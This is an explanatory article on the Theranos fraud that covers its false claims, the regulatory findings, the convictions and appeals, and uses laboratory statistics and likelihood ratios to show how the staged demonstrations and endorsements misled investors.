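# Theranos and how to judge founders' claims about emerging technology

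## What Theranos claimed and what became of it

Theranos was a private American company that sold blood tests to the public between 2013 and 2016. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and its president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, told investors, business partners and reporters that the company had built a compact machine that could run a full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. The only Theranos device ever used to test patients handled about a dozen kinds of test, and the company ran most of the rest on other manufacturers' machines. Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud in 2022.

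Theranos has since become a standard comparison for founders who promise a technology that outsiders cannot yet examine. Whether the comparison is fair in a given case depends on details that people tend to leave out of the story. Theranos had a real device, real laboratories and paying customers, and it spent ten years on research before it opened to the public.

### The company and its machines

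Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19, after leaving Stanford University in her second year. She wanted blood tests to use a fingerstick sample, a few drops from a pricked finger, instead of a venous draw, which fills one or more tubes through a needle in the arm. By the end of 2010 she had raised more than $92 million in venture capital.

A laboratory uses a different procedure, called an assay, to measure each substance in blood. Assays use several methods, and an analyzer, the machine that runs assays, usually handles only some of these methods. A conventional laboratory therefore keeps a range of large analyzers and distributes tubes of blood among them. Holmes's plan required one small machine to do the work of many, with far less blood.

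The first Theranos analyzer to reach patients, the Edison, fell well short of that. The SEC (2018), the US agency that polices the sale of shares, said in a complaint against Balwani that the Edison performed only immunochemistry, a method that uses antibodies to detect a substance, and processed one sample at a time. In 2009 the company turned to a successor, the miniLab, which Holmes and Balwani hoped would one day combine several methods in one box. When they spoke to outsiders, they did not keep the two machines' names apart. They referred to a single revolutionary analyzer variously as the TSPU (for Theranos Sample Processing Unit), the Edison or the minilab, according to the Department of Justice's *Theranos Founder and Former Chief Operating Officer Charged*. An investor who heard about "the analyzer" could not easily tell whether the speaker meant the limited machine that existed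 or the broader one still in development.

Balwani, then Holmes's boyfriend, joined Theranos in 2009, when it was close to running out of money. He guaranteed a line of credit for the company, then became its president and chief operating officer. Holmes concentrated on devices, the board and outside partnerships, while Balwani managed software, staff and operations, including the laboratory that tested patients. The company had no other senior managing executives. At their trials, the two disputed who had been responsible for what. But the *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025) of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviewed both convictions, records that both dealt with investors and regularly received the company's financial figures.

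### Two contracts and a launch

In early 2010 Holmes and Balwani decided to sell tests to ordinary shoppers. They signed a contract with the pharmacy chain Walgreens in July and another with the grocery chain Safeway in September. They planned to put miniLabs in the stores so that customers could have blood tests done while they shopped. The SEC alleges that they told Walgreens executives that the miniLab could perform about 90 percent of the tests of a large central laboratory, and that Theranos could run hundreds of tests from a fingerstick and return results in under an hour. In its written materials, Theranos promised that testing in stores could begin by the end of that year. The miniLab was not ready for commercial use in 2010 and was still not ready three years later.

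Two federal agencies oversee blood testing in the United States. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) inspects clinical laboratories, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including the analyzers and test kits that manufacturers sell. The FDA has historically not required clearance for laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and uses itself. Holmes and Balwani told partners and investors that Theranos's tests belonged to this category and that the company was seeking FDA approval voluntarily. According to the SEC, FDA officials told the pair in meetings and letters from late 2013 through 2014 that the analyzer and its tests did need clearance or approval. The FDA cleared one Theranos test, for a herpes virus, in July 2015.

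Walgreens had raised the same worry in 2011, and the two companies rewrote their contract the next year. In the first phase, couriers would carry samples from the stores to Theranos's central laboratories, where the miniLab would test them. The miniLabs would move into the stores only after regulators had approved them.

As the September 2013 launch approached, Theranos had not finished building the other testing methods into the miniLab or completed the scientific checks needed to use even one test on patients. Holmes and Balwani decided to use the Edison instead. Because it could perform only one method, in July 2013 they also asked their engineers to modify third-party commercial analyzers, which normally took venous samples, to accept fingerstick samples. The company's scientists had two months to prepare as many tests as they could. The service opened on schedule at a Walgreens in Palo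 Alto, California, and later spread to more than 40 of the chain's stores. Safeway spent $350 million fitting out clinics in 800 of its own stores, but the national service never began there, and the deal ended in 2015.

### The claim as investors and the public heard it

The launch announcement promised that customers could get any test a clinician might order from "as little as a few drops of blood", with results within hours. An accompanying article in *The Wall Street Journal*, for which Holmes gave an interview, described devices that "automate and miniaturize more than 1,000 laboratory tests" and processes that were faster, cheaper and more accurate than conventional ones. In June 2014 *Fortune* reported that Theranos already offered more than 200 tests without a syringe and bought no analyzers from other companies.

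Investors heard the same account in more detail. According to the SEC, they understood that Theranos would collect a fingerstick sample, place it on a cartridge and insert that into a single analyzer of its own, which would produce the results. The analyzer could be placed outside a traditional laboratory and would be faster, cheaper and more accurate than such laboratories. A slide in the company's presentation read, "Theranos runs any test available in central laboratories, and processes all sample types." Balwani told one investor in 2014 that the company's laboratory was already running between 150 and 200 fingerstick tests.

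Theranos claimed that a fingerstick sample was enough, that one machine could run nearly every test, that it was already using that machine on patients, and that its results were better than those of ordinary laboratories. The laboratory's division of work contradicts both claims about the machine. Of more than 200 tests on the menu, the Edison ran at most 12 and the miniLab ran none. Modified third-party analyzers ran another 50 to 60. For the remaining hundred or more, Theranos used the same kinds of standard equipment as its competitors or sent the samples to outside laboratories. By these figures, at most about 70 tests used fingerstick samples, so the claim that a fingerstick was enough was only partly true. As for the claim of better results, former employees testified that the Edison consistently failed its quality checks.

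These numbers are allegations from a complaint, but evidence at the criminal trials supports the central one. The Ninth Circuit notes that Theranos developed 300 assays for small samples during Holmes's years there and that only twelve of them ran on the Edison. The record also shows that the company's scientists had worked on the problem at length, but Holmes and Balwani sold the intended result as a finished product.

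Holmes and Balwani needed money at the time. Theranos had no revenue in 2012 or 2013, according to its corporate controller, and lost $57 million and $92 million in those years. In November 2013 Balwani told Holmes that $15 million in cash remained, while the company was spending up to $2 million a week. Between late 2013 and 2015 the two raised more than $700 million. Investors paid a share price that valued the company at about $9 billion, and Holmes owned half of it. Axios' *SEC charges Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes with "massive fraud"* (2018) lists the media owner Rupert Murdoch, the Oracle founder Larry Ellison and members of the family that founded Walmart among the investors. Two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, sat on the board, as did James Mattis, a general who later became secretary of defense. Balwani drafted projections for investors that showed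 revenue of more than $100 million for 2014 and about $1 billion for 2015, but actual revenue in 2014 was little more than $100,000.

### The collapse

In October 2015 John Carreyrou, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, revealed that Theranos ran most of its tests on conventional machines and that results from the Edison might be wrong. Theranos called the report factually and scientifically mistaken. Late that year CMS inspected the company's laboratory in Newark, California, without notice and concluded that its deficiencies put patients' health in "immediate jeopardy". The inspectors found quality-control failures on both the Edison and the modified third-party analyzers.

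The business collapsed during 2016. In May Theranos voided two years of Edison results, and Balwani left. Walgreens ended the partnership in June and closed the testing centers in its stores. In July CMS revoked the Newark laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from owning or running a clinical laboratory for two years. In October Theranos announced that it would shut its laboratories and testing centers, dismiss about 340 people and focus on the miniLab. By then *Forbes* had cut its estimate of Holmes's fortune from $4.5 billion in 2015 to zero.

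Theranos lasted almost two more years. In 2017 it agreed to refund $4.65 million to customers in Arizona, where it had sold 1.5 million tests, according to the state. A $100 million loan from Fortress Investment Group, secured by Theranos's patents, kept it solvent into 2018. The company found no buyer, and in September 2018 it began to dissolve, which left its shares worthless.

### Charges, sentences and appeals

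In March 2018 the SEC brought the first charges, a civil case accusing Theranos, Holmes and Balwani of deceiving investors. Holmes settled at once without admitting or denying the allegations; Balwani did not settle. Under the terms described in the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), Holmes agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty, return 18.9 million shares, give up her voting control and accept a ten-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company.

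In June 2018, a federal grand jury indicted Holmes and Balwani on charges of defrauding investors and patients. The court tried them separately because Holmes said Balwani had abused her during their relationship, which he denies. In January 2022, a jury convicted Holmes on four counts concerning investors and acquitted her on those concerning patients. Another jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts that July.

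Judge Edward Davila found that the fraud had cost at least ten victims a total of $120 million. Federal sentencing guidelines then gave a range of 135 to 168 months for both defendants. Davila sentenced Holmes to 135 months, or eleven and a quarter years, and Balwani to 155, just under thirteen years. He also ordered them to pay $452 million in restitution, with each liable for the full amount. Of this, $397 million was for twelve investors and $54.5 million was for Walgreens and Safeway.

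Both appealed, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed the convictions, sentences and restitution in February 2025. The court found that former laboratory directors had testified as ordinary witnesses but had given some expert scientific opinion, which has to meet stricter rules. It held the error harmless because the directors would easily have qualified as experts and prosecutors had ample other evidence, much of it on matters unrelated to the Edison's accuracy, such as finances and partnerships. The court also found that Davila should have considered whether the investors' shares kept any value after the fraud came to light, but it held this error harmless too because, on his own findings, the investors had lost everything they put in. The court issued an amended opinion in December 2025 and refused to rehear the case. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's appeal (Law360,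 *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*).

Holmes entered a federal prison camp in Bryan, Texas, in May 2023. In 2025 she asked the Trump administration to commute her sentence, which would shorten it but leave the conviction in place. The request was still under review in January 2026, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026), and her listed release date was then December 30, 2031. Davila cut the sentence by twelve months in March 2026, after the sentencing guidelines changed. She now has approval to move to a halfway house near Austin on August 23, 2027, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway house in August 2027* (2026).

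Theranos returned to the news in the autumn of 2026 with *You Can See Everything*, a documentary by Nathan Fielder and Lance Oppenheim about Holmes and her partner, Billy Evans, who has run her X account since she went to prison (Novak, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes's Social Media Feed Hits Different*). Evans has his own blood-testing company, Haemanthus, which plans to start with pets. According to press reports in 2025, Holmes was advising him from prison. The company replied that she had "zero involvement", though in the film Evans calls the venture "Theranos 2.0".

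## What it takes to show that a blood test works

Holmes and Balwani told investors that Theranos's results were more accurate than those of ordinary laboratories. Nobody can check that claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify the test, the machine, the type of sample or the standard of comparison. A narrower claim would be easier to check, for example that a particular machine measures cholesterol in a fingerstick sample to within 10 percent of a reference laboratory's result for 95 patients out of 100. A claim is verifiable when people independent of the claimant can test it by a method the claimant does not control, and when that test would expose a failure. Clinical laboratories have routine methods for doing this, and most of the evidence about Theranos's accuracy comes from those methods.

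### Bias and imprecision

Bias is a steady error in one direction. A machine that reads every cholesterol sample 9 percent too low is biased. Imprecision is the scatter in a machine's results when it measures the same blood repeatedly. Laboratories express imprecision as the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the repeated results divided by their average. If the results for one sample average 200 with a standard deviation of 6, the CV is 3 percent. When results follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95 percent within two.

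A patient who repeats an imprecise test will get different results, and averaging several of them reduces the error. Repeating a biased test on the same machine gives the same wrong result, so detecting bias requires comparison with another method.

US laboratory rules set a total allowable error, which covers bias and scatter together. For total cholesterol, the limit is 10 percent in either direction, according to *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* (Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016), which compared Theranos with two large laboratories. A machine with a bias of 9 percent is close to that limit even before scatter is counted.

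### A cholesterol test near the cut-off

Suppose a patient's true total cholesterol is 190 milligrams per deciliter, and a doctor treats anything above 200 as high. The machine has no bias and a CV of 3 percent, so the standard deviation of its results at this level is 0.03 × 190 = 5.7. The cut-off is 10 above the true value, or 10 ÷ 5.7 = 1.75 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 4 percent of them will fall above the cut-off and wrongly flag the patient as high. If the CV is 10 percent, the standard deviation is 19, the cut-off is only 0.53 standard deviations away, and the test wrongly flags the patient about 30 percent of the time.

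| Imprecision (CV) | Standard deviation | Distance to the cut-off, in standard deviations | Chance of a false flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.7 | 1.75 | 4% |
| 5% | 9.5 | 1.05 | 15% |
| 10% | 19 | 0.53 | 30% |
| 30% | 57 | 0.18 | 43% |

Bias can cause more errors than this. If a patient's true value is 210 and the machine has a CV of 3 percent, a test without bias misses the high cholesterol about 6 percent of the time. If the machine also reads 9.3 percent too low, the gap Kidd and colleagues measured for Theranos, its results center on about 190 and the test misses the high cholesterol about 95 percent of the time.

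The same arithmetic shows why individual cases are weak evidence of accuracy. The machine with a CV of 10 percent gives the first patient the right answer 70 percent of the time, so a satisfied customer proves little. A wrong result doesn't prove much either, since good laboratories also make errors. According to the Ninth Circuit, one woman testified at the criminal trials that Theranos had reported her as HIV-positive and that two later tests were negative. Her case shows how an error can harm a patient, but measuring a laboratory's error rate requires a large number of samples.

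### How laboratories check their machines

In quality control, staff run a sample of known value before they test patients. If the result falls outside an acceptable range, often within two standard deviations of the known value, the machine has failed the check and staff have to find out why. Even a sound machine fails about one check in twenty by chance when the range is two standard deviations, so a single failure means little, but a high failure rate is a warning.

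Laboratories run quality control themselves, and proficiency testing adds an outside check. A program approved by CMS sends identical samples to many laboratories and compares their results. This is informative only if a laboratory handles the samples as it handles patients' blood and runs them on the machines it uses for patients. New inventions are also difficult to check this way, because programs often grade a laboratory against others that use the same equipment. If only one company owns a machine, there are no outside laboratories to compare it with.

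In a method comparison, staff run the same blood on the new machine and on a trusted one, then look at the differences between the results. They do this for many patients, whose values range from low to high. This bears most directly on a claim like Theranos's, because it shows whether doctors would get the same answer from the new machine as from the trusted one.

### Why a few drops of blood are difficult

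Theranos usually collected no more than 150 microliters of blood, while a conventional draw takes at least ten times as much. Blood from a finger also differs in quality from blood from a vein. Adam Rosendorff, a former director of the Theranos laboratory, testified that hemolysis, the bursting of red blood cells, was more common in the company's fingerstick samples than in venous ones. Burst cells spill their contents into the sample, which interferes with many measurements. For example, red cells contain far more potassium than the surrounding fluid does, so a damaged sample can make a healthy patient's potassium level look dangerously high.

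Drops from the same finger also vary in their mixture of cells, plasma and tissue fluid, and a small sample evens out less of this variation than a full tube. The volume of a small sample is also hard to measure. *A review of microsampling techniques and their social impact* (Lei and Prow, 2019) describes this problem for blood dried on a card. Blood with a high proportion of red cells makes a smaller spot, so a disc of fixed size punched from the card can hold more or less blood than intended. The review cites a variation in volume of 30 percent for this method, against less than 5 percent for a newer device that soaks up a fixed 10 microliters.

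Many commercial analyzers need more liquid than a finger prick supplies. A laboratory can make up the volume by diluting the blood, but dilution weakens the signal. After a tenfold dilution, staff have to multiply the machine's reading by ten, which also multiplies its background error. Small volumes also magnify handling errors. A mistake of one microliter is 1 percent of a 100-microliter sample but 10 percent of a 10-microliter one. Each assay uses up some blood, so after a long list of tests the laboratory may have none left to repeat a doubtful result.

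Fingerstick testing is still possible. Hospitals have screened newborns with dried blood spots since the 1960s. Lei and Prow also describe a card that filters plasma from a small blood sample. In one study, the measured vitamin D level was 19.8 nanograms per milliliter with the card, with a CV of 4.4 percent, and 22.2 with conventional preparation, with a CV of 1.8 percent. That is a good result for so little blood, but the researchers measured only one substance and used a mass spectrometer, a specialized laboratory instrument.

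Portable machines tend to lose some accuracy. *Free-Living Humans Cross Cardiovascular Disease Risk Categories Due to Daily Rhythms*, a study whose participants tested their own cholesterol, reports that their fingerstick meter put people in the correct risk category in 84 to 86 percent of trials. Its average total error was 13 percent, against a usual standard of 8.9 percent. Theranos claimed to combine small samples, a small machine, hundreds of tests and better accuracy than a full laboratory. Other companies had managed parts of this, but evidence for one part did not show that the whole combination would work.

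### Quality checks in the Theranos laboratory

Theranos reported results from very different kinds of equipment. By the SEC's count, the Edison ran at most 12 of the more than 200 tests Theranos offered, so an accurate result was usually no evidence that the Edison worked. According to the Ninth Circuit, Holmes and Balwani wanted as many tests as possible on the Edison and pushed laboratory staff to move them there, although the staff had raised concerns about its accuracy.

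Erika Cheung, who joined Theranos as a laboratory associate straight from college and later complained to regulators, ran quality control on the Edison. *Startup Ethics*, an article on the conduct of the company's scientists and engineers, describes an episode from her testimony. After an order came in for a vitamin D test, the Edison failed its quality check twice. A colleague from research and development then deleted two data points as outliers, tested the patient's sample and sent out a result. Cheung testified that this happened frequently and that the laboratory had no definition of an outlier. If staff can delete whichever readings cause a failure, a machine can pass its check without working any better.

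Cheung extrapolated from the failures she saw to estimate that the system failed one in four quality checks. The figure does not measure errors in patients' results. The Ninth Circuit notes that the laboratory did not test patients' samples on devices that had failed a check. Cheung worried that switching devices did not fix the underlying problem. If all the devices give results that vary too widely, some will still pass on a given day by luck, and they will be no better than the ones staff set aside.

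The CMS inspectors found a similar rate. *Theranos on the Ropes as Scathing Regulatory Report Is Made Public* (Parloff, 2016) quotes *The Wall Street Journal*'s account of the unredacted inspection report, which said that 29 percent of the quality checks on Theranos's own devices in October 2014 fell outside the company's acceptable range. Under the two-standard-deviation rule, about 5 percent would fall outside it by chance. The Edison's vitamin B12 test was very imprecise, with CVs between 34.3 and 48.5 percent in quality checks in January 2015, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal inspection finds Theranos devices often failed its own quality tests*. With a CV of 40 percent, about a third of results differ from the average by more than 40 percent.

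Theranos also started testing patients without a quality-control procedure for the Edison. CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter to the company, cited the laboratory for having no such procedure before May 15, 2014, eight months after the launch. Theranos answered that it had run checks before that date, and its data confirmed this. But CMS objected that the company had not explained how staff decided how many checks to run, how often to run them or what counted as a pass.

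Proficiency testing should have been a check that Theranos did not control. Mark Pandori, another former laboratory director, testified that the company ran its proficiency samples on third-party analyzers while it tested patients on its own devices. Good scores would have shown only that other manufacturers' machines worked. When staff ran the same tests on both kinds of machine, Pandori saw "large differences", though he said only an expert would recognize them as large. Rosendorff testified that management was unwilling to do proficiency testing as federal regulations required.

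The laboratory also had trouble with commercial equipment. In one round of proficiency testing in 2014, it used a Siemens Immulite 2000 to measure troponin, a protein that doctors measure to diagnose heart attacks, and four of its five results fell outside the acceptable range for all participants. Theranos said it had no peer group for that machine, and appears to have derived its own range from other groups' averages. CMS called that range inappropriate.

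Theranos had done its own method comparison in an internal study. Inspectors picked nine vitamin D samples from it at random, and the Edison's results differed from those of conventional machines by 21 to 130 percent, according to Managed Care's *Federal Report*. Nine samples are too few to give a reliable average error, but gaps this large are hard to explain as random variation. In the plasma-card study, small-sample and conventional results for vitamin D differed by about 11 percent.

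### The inspection and the voided results

The CMS finding of "immediate jeopardy" concerned hematology, the testing of blood cells and clotting, though it is often taken as a verdict on the Edison. CMS uses the term when a laboratory's failings have caused, are causing or are likely to cause serious injury or death, as The Washington Post's *CMS* (2016) explains. The deficient tests included prothrombin time, which measures how quickly blood clots, according to Dark Daily (2016). The Edison performed only immunochemistry, so the laboratory must have run these tests on other machines.

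Theranos replied publicly that the finding applied to one area and not to the whole laboratory, according to KQED's *Government Says Theranos Lab Problems Pose Immediate Jeopardy to Patients*. That was correct, but the area, hematology, was important, and such failures were rare. Of more than 17,000 laboratories that inspectors surveyed, only 95 had deficiencies in hematology, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*. *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* (Groden, 2016) reports that Theranos gave hematology results to 81 patients over six months despite erratic quality control. CMS also found the laboratory in breach of four broader conditions, covering its analytic systems, director, technical supervisor and testing personnel. In March 2016 CMS rejected the company's plan of correction as incomplete and wrote that parts of it showed "a lack of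 understanding" of the federal requirements.

The clearest evidence against the Edison itself comes from the work of Kingshuk Das, whom Holmes hired as a laboratory director to respond to the inspectors. In February 2016, before he started work, Theranos had proposed voiding only some of the Edison's results. It would group quality-control data into batches of ten consecutive checks and void the patient results from any period in which the CV exceeded 30 percent. This standard was very loose, since in the cholesterol example a machine at that limit wrongly flags the patient 43 percent of the time.

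Das and the laboratory then carried out a wider retrospective analysis of validation reports, quality-control data from 2014 and 2015, and the distribution of patients' results. They concluded that there was "a possible patient impact for every test reported" from the Edison, and Das judged the device unsuitable for clinical use. Theranos voided all the Edison's patient results, and the Ninth Circuit treated that decision as an admission that the results had always been unreliable.

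Holmes told Das that the laboratory's procedures were at fault, not the device. Her explanation deserves some weight, because careless staff can get bad results from a good machine, and the inspectors had found plenty of carelessness. But Das relied on validation data as well as daily quality control. Laboratories collect validation data to show that an assay works before they offer it to patients. Das told Holmes that, on this evidence, the instruments had apparently not performed "from the very beginning", which poor routine work in 2014 and 2015 cannot explain.

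### The comparison with Quest and LabCorp

Kidd and colleagues, most of them at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, published the first independent comparison in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* in March 2016. They had collected the blood in the last week of July 2015, almost three months before Carreyrou's first article.

The researchers recruited 60 healthy adults in the Phoenix area, who fasted and avoided exercise during the study. Each gave blood four times within six and a half hours. At the first and last draws, staff took blood from a vein and divided it among six sets of tubes for Quest and LabCorp, the two largest US testing companies. In between, each participant had one fingerstick at each of two stores that offered Theranos tests. The researchers ordered 22 measurements, including cholesterol and blood-cell counts, on each of the 14 samples per person.

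Theranos failed to return 2.2 percent of the measurements, against 0.2 percent for LabCorp and none for Quest. It flagged 12.2 percent of measurements as abnormal, while LabCorp flagged 8.3 percent and Quest 7.5 percent. For someone taking all 22 tests, the difference amounts to about one extra abnormal result. The three companies agreed well on some tests, such as triglycerides and red-cell counts. At a cholesterol level of 200, however, Theranos's results were 9.3 percent lower than those of the conventional laboratories, which agreed with each other to within 1.9 percent. If a machine with that bias also had a coefficient of variation of 3 percent, about 40 percent of its results would fall outside the 10 percent allowance.

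Kidd and colleagues acknowledge several of the comparison's limits. They could not split a fingerstick sample and test it twice, so they could not measure how closely Theranos's results on the same sample agreed. All the participants were healthy, so the study does not show how the tests performed on very high or low values. The researchers also knew nothing about Theranos's equipment and could not tell whether a difference came from the fingerstick, the handling of the sample or the analyzer. Most of the 22 measurements were general chemistry or cell counts, which the Edison could not perform. The study therefore probably tested fingerstick blood on modified commercial analyzers, and it adds little evidence about the Edison.

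Theranos executives called the study "flawed and inaccurate" in a letter dated March 24, 2016, before it was published (Miliard, *Theranos results differed from Quest, LabCorp enough to impact care decisions*). They argued that a large venous draw before a fingerstick could have distorted some results and caused more rejected samples. They also accused two of the researchers, Eric Schadt and Joel Dudley, of a conflict of interest because of their ties to NuMedii, which Theranos described as a potential competitor. Schadt and Dudley replied that NuMedii worked on drug discovery and had no plans to enter blood testing. They added that the venous draw had come first only half the time (Parloff, 2016, *Theranos Is Dealt Another Blow, With 'Abnormal' Results In New Lab Study*).

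Their answer about the order of the draws is only partly convincing. The published schedule pairs each fingerstick with a venous draw, and the fingerstick comes first in one of the two pairs, but every participant gave blood from a vein before either fingerstick. However, a lasting effect of that first draw should also have affected the final venous samples, and the statistical analysis adjusted for collection time. The order is therefore an unlikely explanation for the cholesterol gap.

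Theranos made a stronger objection when it said that the researchers should have included a gold-standard reference laboratory. Without one, the study could show that Theranos's results differed from those of Quest and LabCorp, but not whose were right. Frederick Kiechle, a pathologist who took no part in the study, agreed with this criticism. He still thought the design was about as good as possible given how little Theranos disclosed, and he saw evidence that Theranos's tests were less precise and accurate than the other two companies' tests. After Theranos asked for the data, Dudley said that the team would publish the full dataset and its code, according to Mount Sinai.

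### What an outsider could have checked before 2015

Before the stores opened in September 2013, an outsider could test the technology only if the company cooperated. A prospective partner could have asked to split blood samples from its own volunteers, send half to a laboratory of its choice and watch the Theranos machine process the rest.

Once the service was on sale, anyone with a doctor's order could run a method comparison without asking Theranos. Kidd and colleagues did so through ordinary retail stores, without examining how the laboratory produced its results. A much smaller study would have revealed the cholesterol bias, if it was already present. Suppose the difference between two laboratories' results varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 6 percent. The average difference across ten people then has a standard error of 6 ÷ √10, or about 1.9 percent, and a bias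 of 9.3 percent is almost five times as large. Such a comparison would have tested the service rather than any particular machine, but if it had included vitamin D, it might well have revealed the Edison's errors too.

Other checks required the laboratory's quality-control data and proficiency results, which outsiders could not see. An investor could have made access to them a condition of investing, and could have asked which machines had produced them. Inspectors had the legal power to see these records. When the inspection report became public in 2016, Stephen Master, a pathologist at Weill Cornell, told *The Wall Street Journal* that this was the first time anyone outside the company had seen data from the Theranos instrument.

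The easiest check required no laboratory. A customer who ordered a range of tests could see whether the technician pricked a finger or drew blood from a vein. Walgreens could see this across its stores, and according to the Ninth Circuit, the high share of venous draws was one reason the company reduced the number of stores that would offer the service.

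## Demonstrations and endorsements that looked like proof

Most investors in Theranos did not see its laboratory data. They met Holmes, watched a demonstration and received a binder of reports, forecasts and press articles. Much of this was impressive, but most of it would have looked the same if the technology had not worked at all.

Evidence tests a claim when the result depends on whether the claim is true. A method comparison does this, because an inaccurate machine will probably give different results from an accurate one. A company can have a famous board member, a favorable magazine profile or a handsome machine whether or not the machine works, so these don't test the claim.

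### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way, so it should not change anyone's mind.

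To use the ratio, convert the starting probability into odds, which are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 5 percent is 5 ÷ 95, or odds of 1 to 19. Then apply this rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an investor gives a company's claim a 5 percent chance of being true and then watches a demonstration that the company controls. The demonstration would go well 96 percent of the time if the technology works. It would still go well 80 percent of the time if the technology doesn't work, because the company chooses the tests and handles the samples. A good demonstration is therefore only 1.2 times as likely if the technology works (0.96 ÷ 0.80), so the odds rise from 1:19 to 1.2:19 and the probability rises to about 6 percent. An independent method comparison might give good results 90 percent of the time if the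 claim is true and only 4.5 percent of the time if it is false. Good results would then be 20 times as likely if the claim is true, and would raise the probability from 5 percent to about 51 percent.

Likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that their errors have no common cause. Five independent endorsements with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 3⁵, or 243. If all five endorsers are repeating what one person told them, the last four add nothing and the ratio stays at 3.

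| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstration the company controls | 96% | 80% | 1.2 | 6% |
| One endorsement | 60% | 20% | 3 | 14% |
| Good result in an independent method comparison | 90% | 4.5% | 20 | 51% |
| Five independent endorsements | 7.8% | 0.03% | 243 | 93% |
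| Five endorsements that repeat one source | 60% | 20% | 3 | 14% |

These ratios are all illustrative, and nobody has measured them for Theranos. The useful part of the exercise is estimating how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, which people easily forget to do.

The investor would learn more from a failed demonstration than from a successful one. With the same figures, the ratio for a failure is 0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 0.2, which cuts the probability from 5 percent to about 1 percent. This protects an audience only if it would see the demonstration fail.

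### What visitors to Theranos saw

According to the SEC, a potential investor usually met Holmes at the company's headquarters, where she described her fear of needles and her hopes for cheaper and faster testing. She and Balwani then often took the visitor to another room to see the analyzers. A technician pricked the visitor's finger and collected the blood in a nanotainer, a tiny tube that Theranos had developed. Staff either put the sample into an analyzer or took it away. Visitors believed that an Edison or a miniLab had tested their blood. But Theranos often used third-party analyzers, because its own machines could not run all the tests it had offered the visitors.

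Employees testified about the same practice at the criminal trials. The Ninth Circuit notes that Theranos secretly sent some of the visitors' samples to third-party devices while the machine in the room ran a "null protocol". The indictment describes this as a program that made the analyzer appear to be working when it was not testing the visitor's blood.

Walgreens executives saw a similar display in July and August 2013, just before the launch. The SEC alleges that, on Holmes's instructions, employees placed Edisons and miniLabs in the room where the executives gave blood, then ran some of the tests on modified third-party machines. The SEC also alleges, according to The Trusted Professional, an accountants' newspaper, that employees put equipment fit only for research in the same room as the clinical laboratory and led pharmacy executives through the room without explaining the difference.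 Fortune (2017) reports that documents from an investors' lawsuit, which drew on depositions from 22 former employees, allege that Theranos also staged fraudulent demonstrations with outside equipment it had secretly bought.

Daniel Edlin, a project manager who reported to Holmes, gave the jury both the prosecution's and the defense's version of the demonstrations. CBS News' *Theranos Trial* reports that prosecutors showed a 2013 email in which managers told him to change or remove certain results, and another with instructions for staff to "hand-off" fingerstick samples to the laboratory. He also testified about a "demo app" that "shielded protocol failures from the client", according to The Almanac.

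Under cross-examination, Edlin said that the null protocol was for guests who wanted to see the machines without having their blood drawn. He said that sending samples to the laboratory copied the procedure planned for the first Walgreens stores. The defense pointed out that a *Wall Street Journal* reporter had gone through that procedure and described it in print. Some demonstrations were meant only to show the device's interface and hardware, according to CBS News' *Elizabeth Holmes' Defense Tries To Pick Apart Damaging Testimony*. Edlin answered "Of course not" when asked whether anyone had been trying to deceive visitors.

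The defense had a point that carrying a sample down the hall to the laboratory deceives nobody if the visitor knows which machine will test it. Edlin's explanation of the null protocol conflicts with the Ninth Circuit's summary, which describes guests who gave blood and were led to believe the device was testing it. The disagreement matters for judging intent, but it makes little difference to what a guest could learn. An analyzer running a null protocol shows only what the analyzer looks like, and a result from a commercial machine is no evidence about whether the analyzer works. An app that hides failures removes the outcome that would have been most informative. A guest would see much the same thing whether or not the device worked, so the likelihood ratio of such a demonstration is close to 1.

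Murdoch took a demonstration fingerstick test and never received the results. In a 2015 email exchange with Holmes, who wanted him on the board, he asked about them. A missing result is more likely if a machine doesn't work than if it does, so this demonstration should have lowered his confidence a little.

Some potential investors tried the service by taking a doctor's order to a Walgreens store. This could have been a real test of the claim that a fingerstick was enough. Suppose the order listed five tests chosen at random from the menu. If the claim were true, no visit would require a needle in the arm. Only about 35 percent of the tests used fingerstick samples, so the actual chance of avoiding the needle was 0.35⁵, or about 0.5 percent. A visit without a needle would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 190 in favor of the claim. Real orders are not random, and Theranos had probably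 prepared the common tests first, so the true ratio would have been lower.

The SEC alleges that Holmes defeated this check by telling employees, with Balwani's knowledge, to remove from potential investors' orders any blood tests that Theranos could not run from a fingerstick. The visit then required only a finger prick whether or not the claim was true, which brought the ratio down to 1. The only remaining clue was that some of the tests the doctor had ordered were missing.

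### The drug-company reports

Theranos studied its technology with drug companies in its early years. In 2010, while negotiating with Walgreens, Holmes sent the chain favorable reports bearing the logos of Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough, and described them as independent technical validation of the device by those companies. She later admitted adding the logos herself. Representatives testified that the companies had neither validated the technology nor authorized the logos. Theranos also gave the reports to investors, who told the court that support from large outside companies had been important to them.

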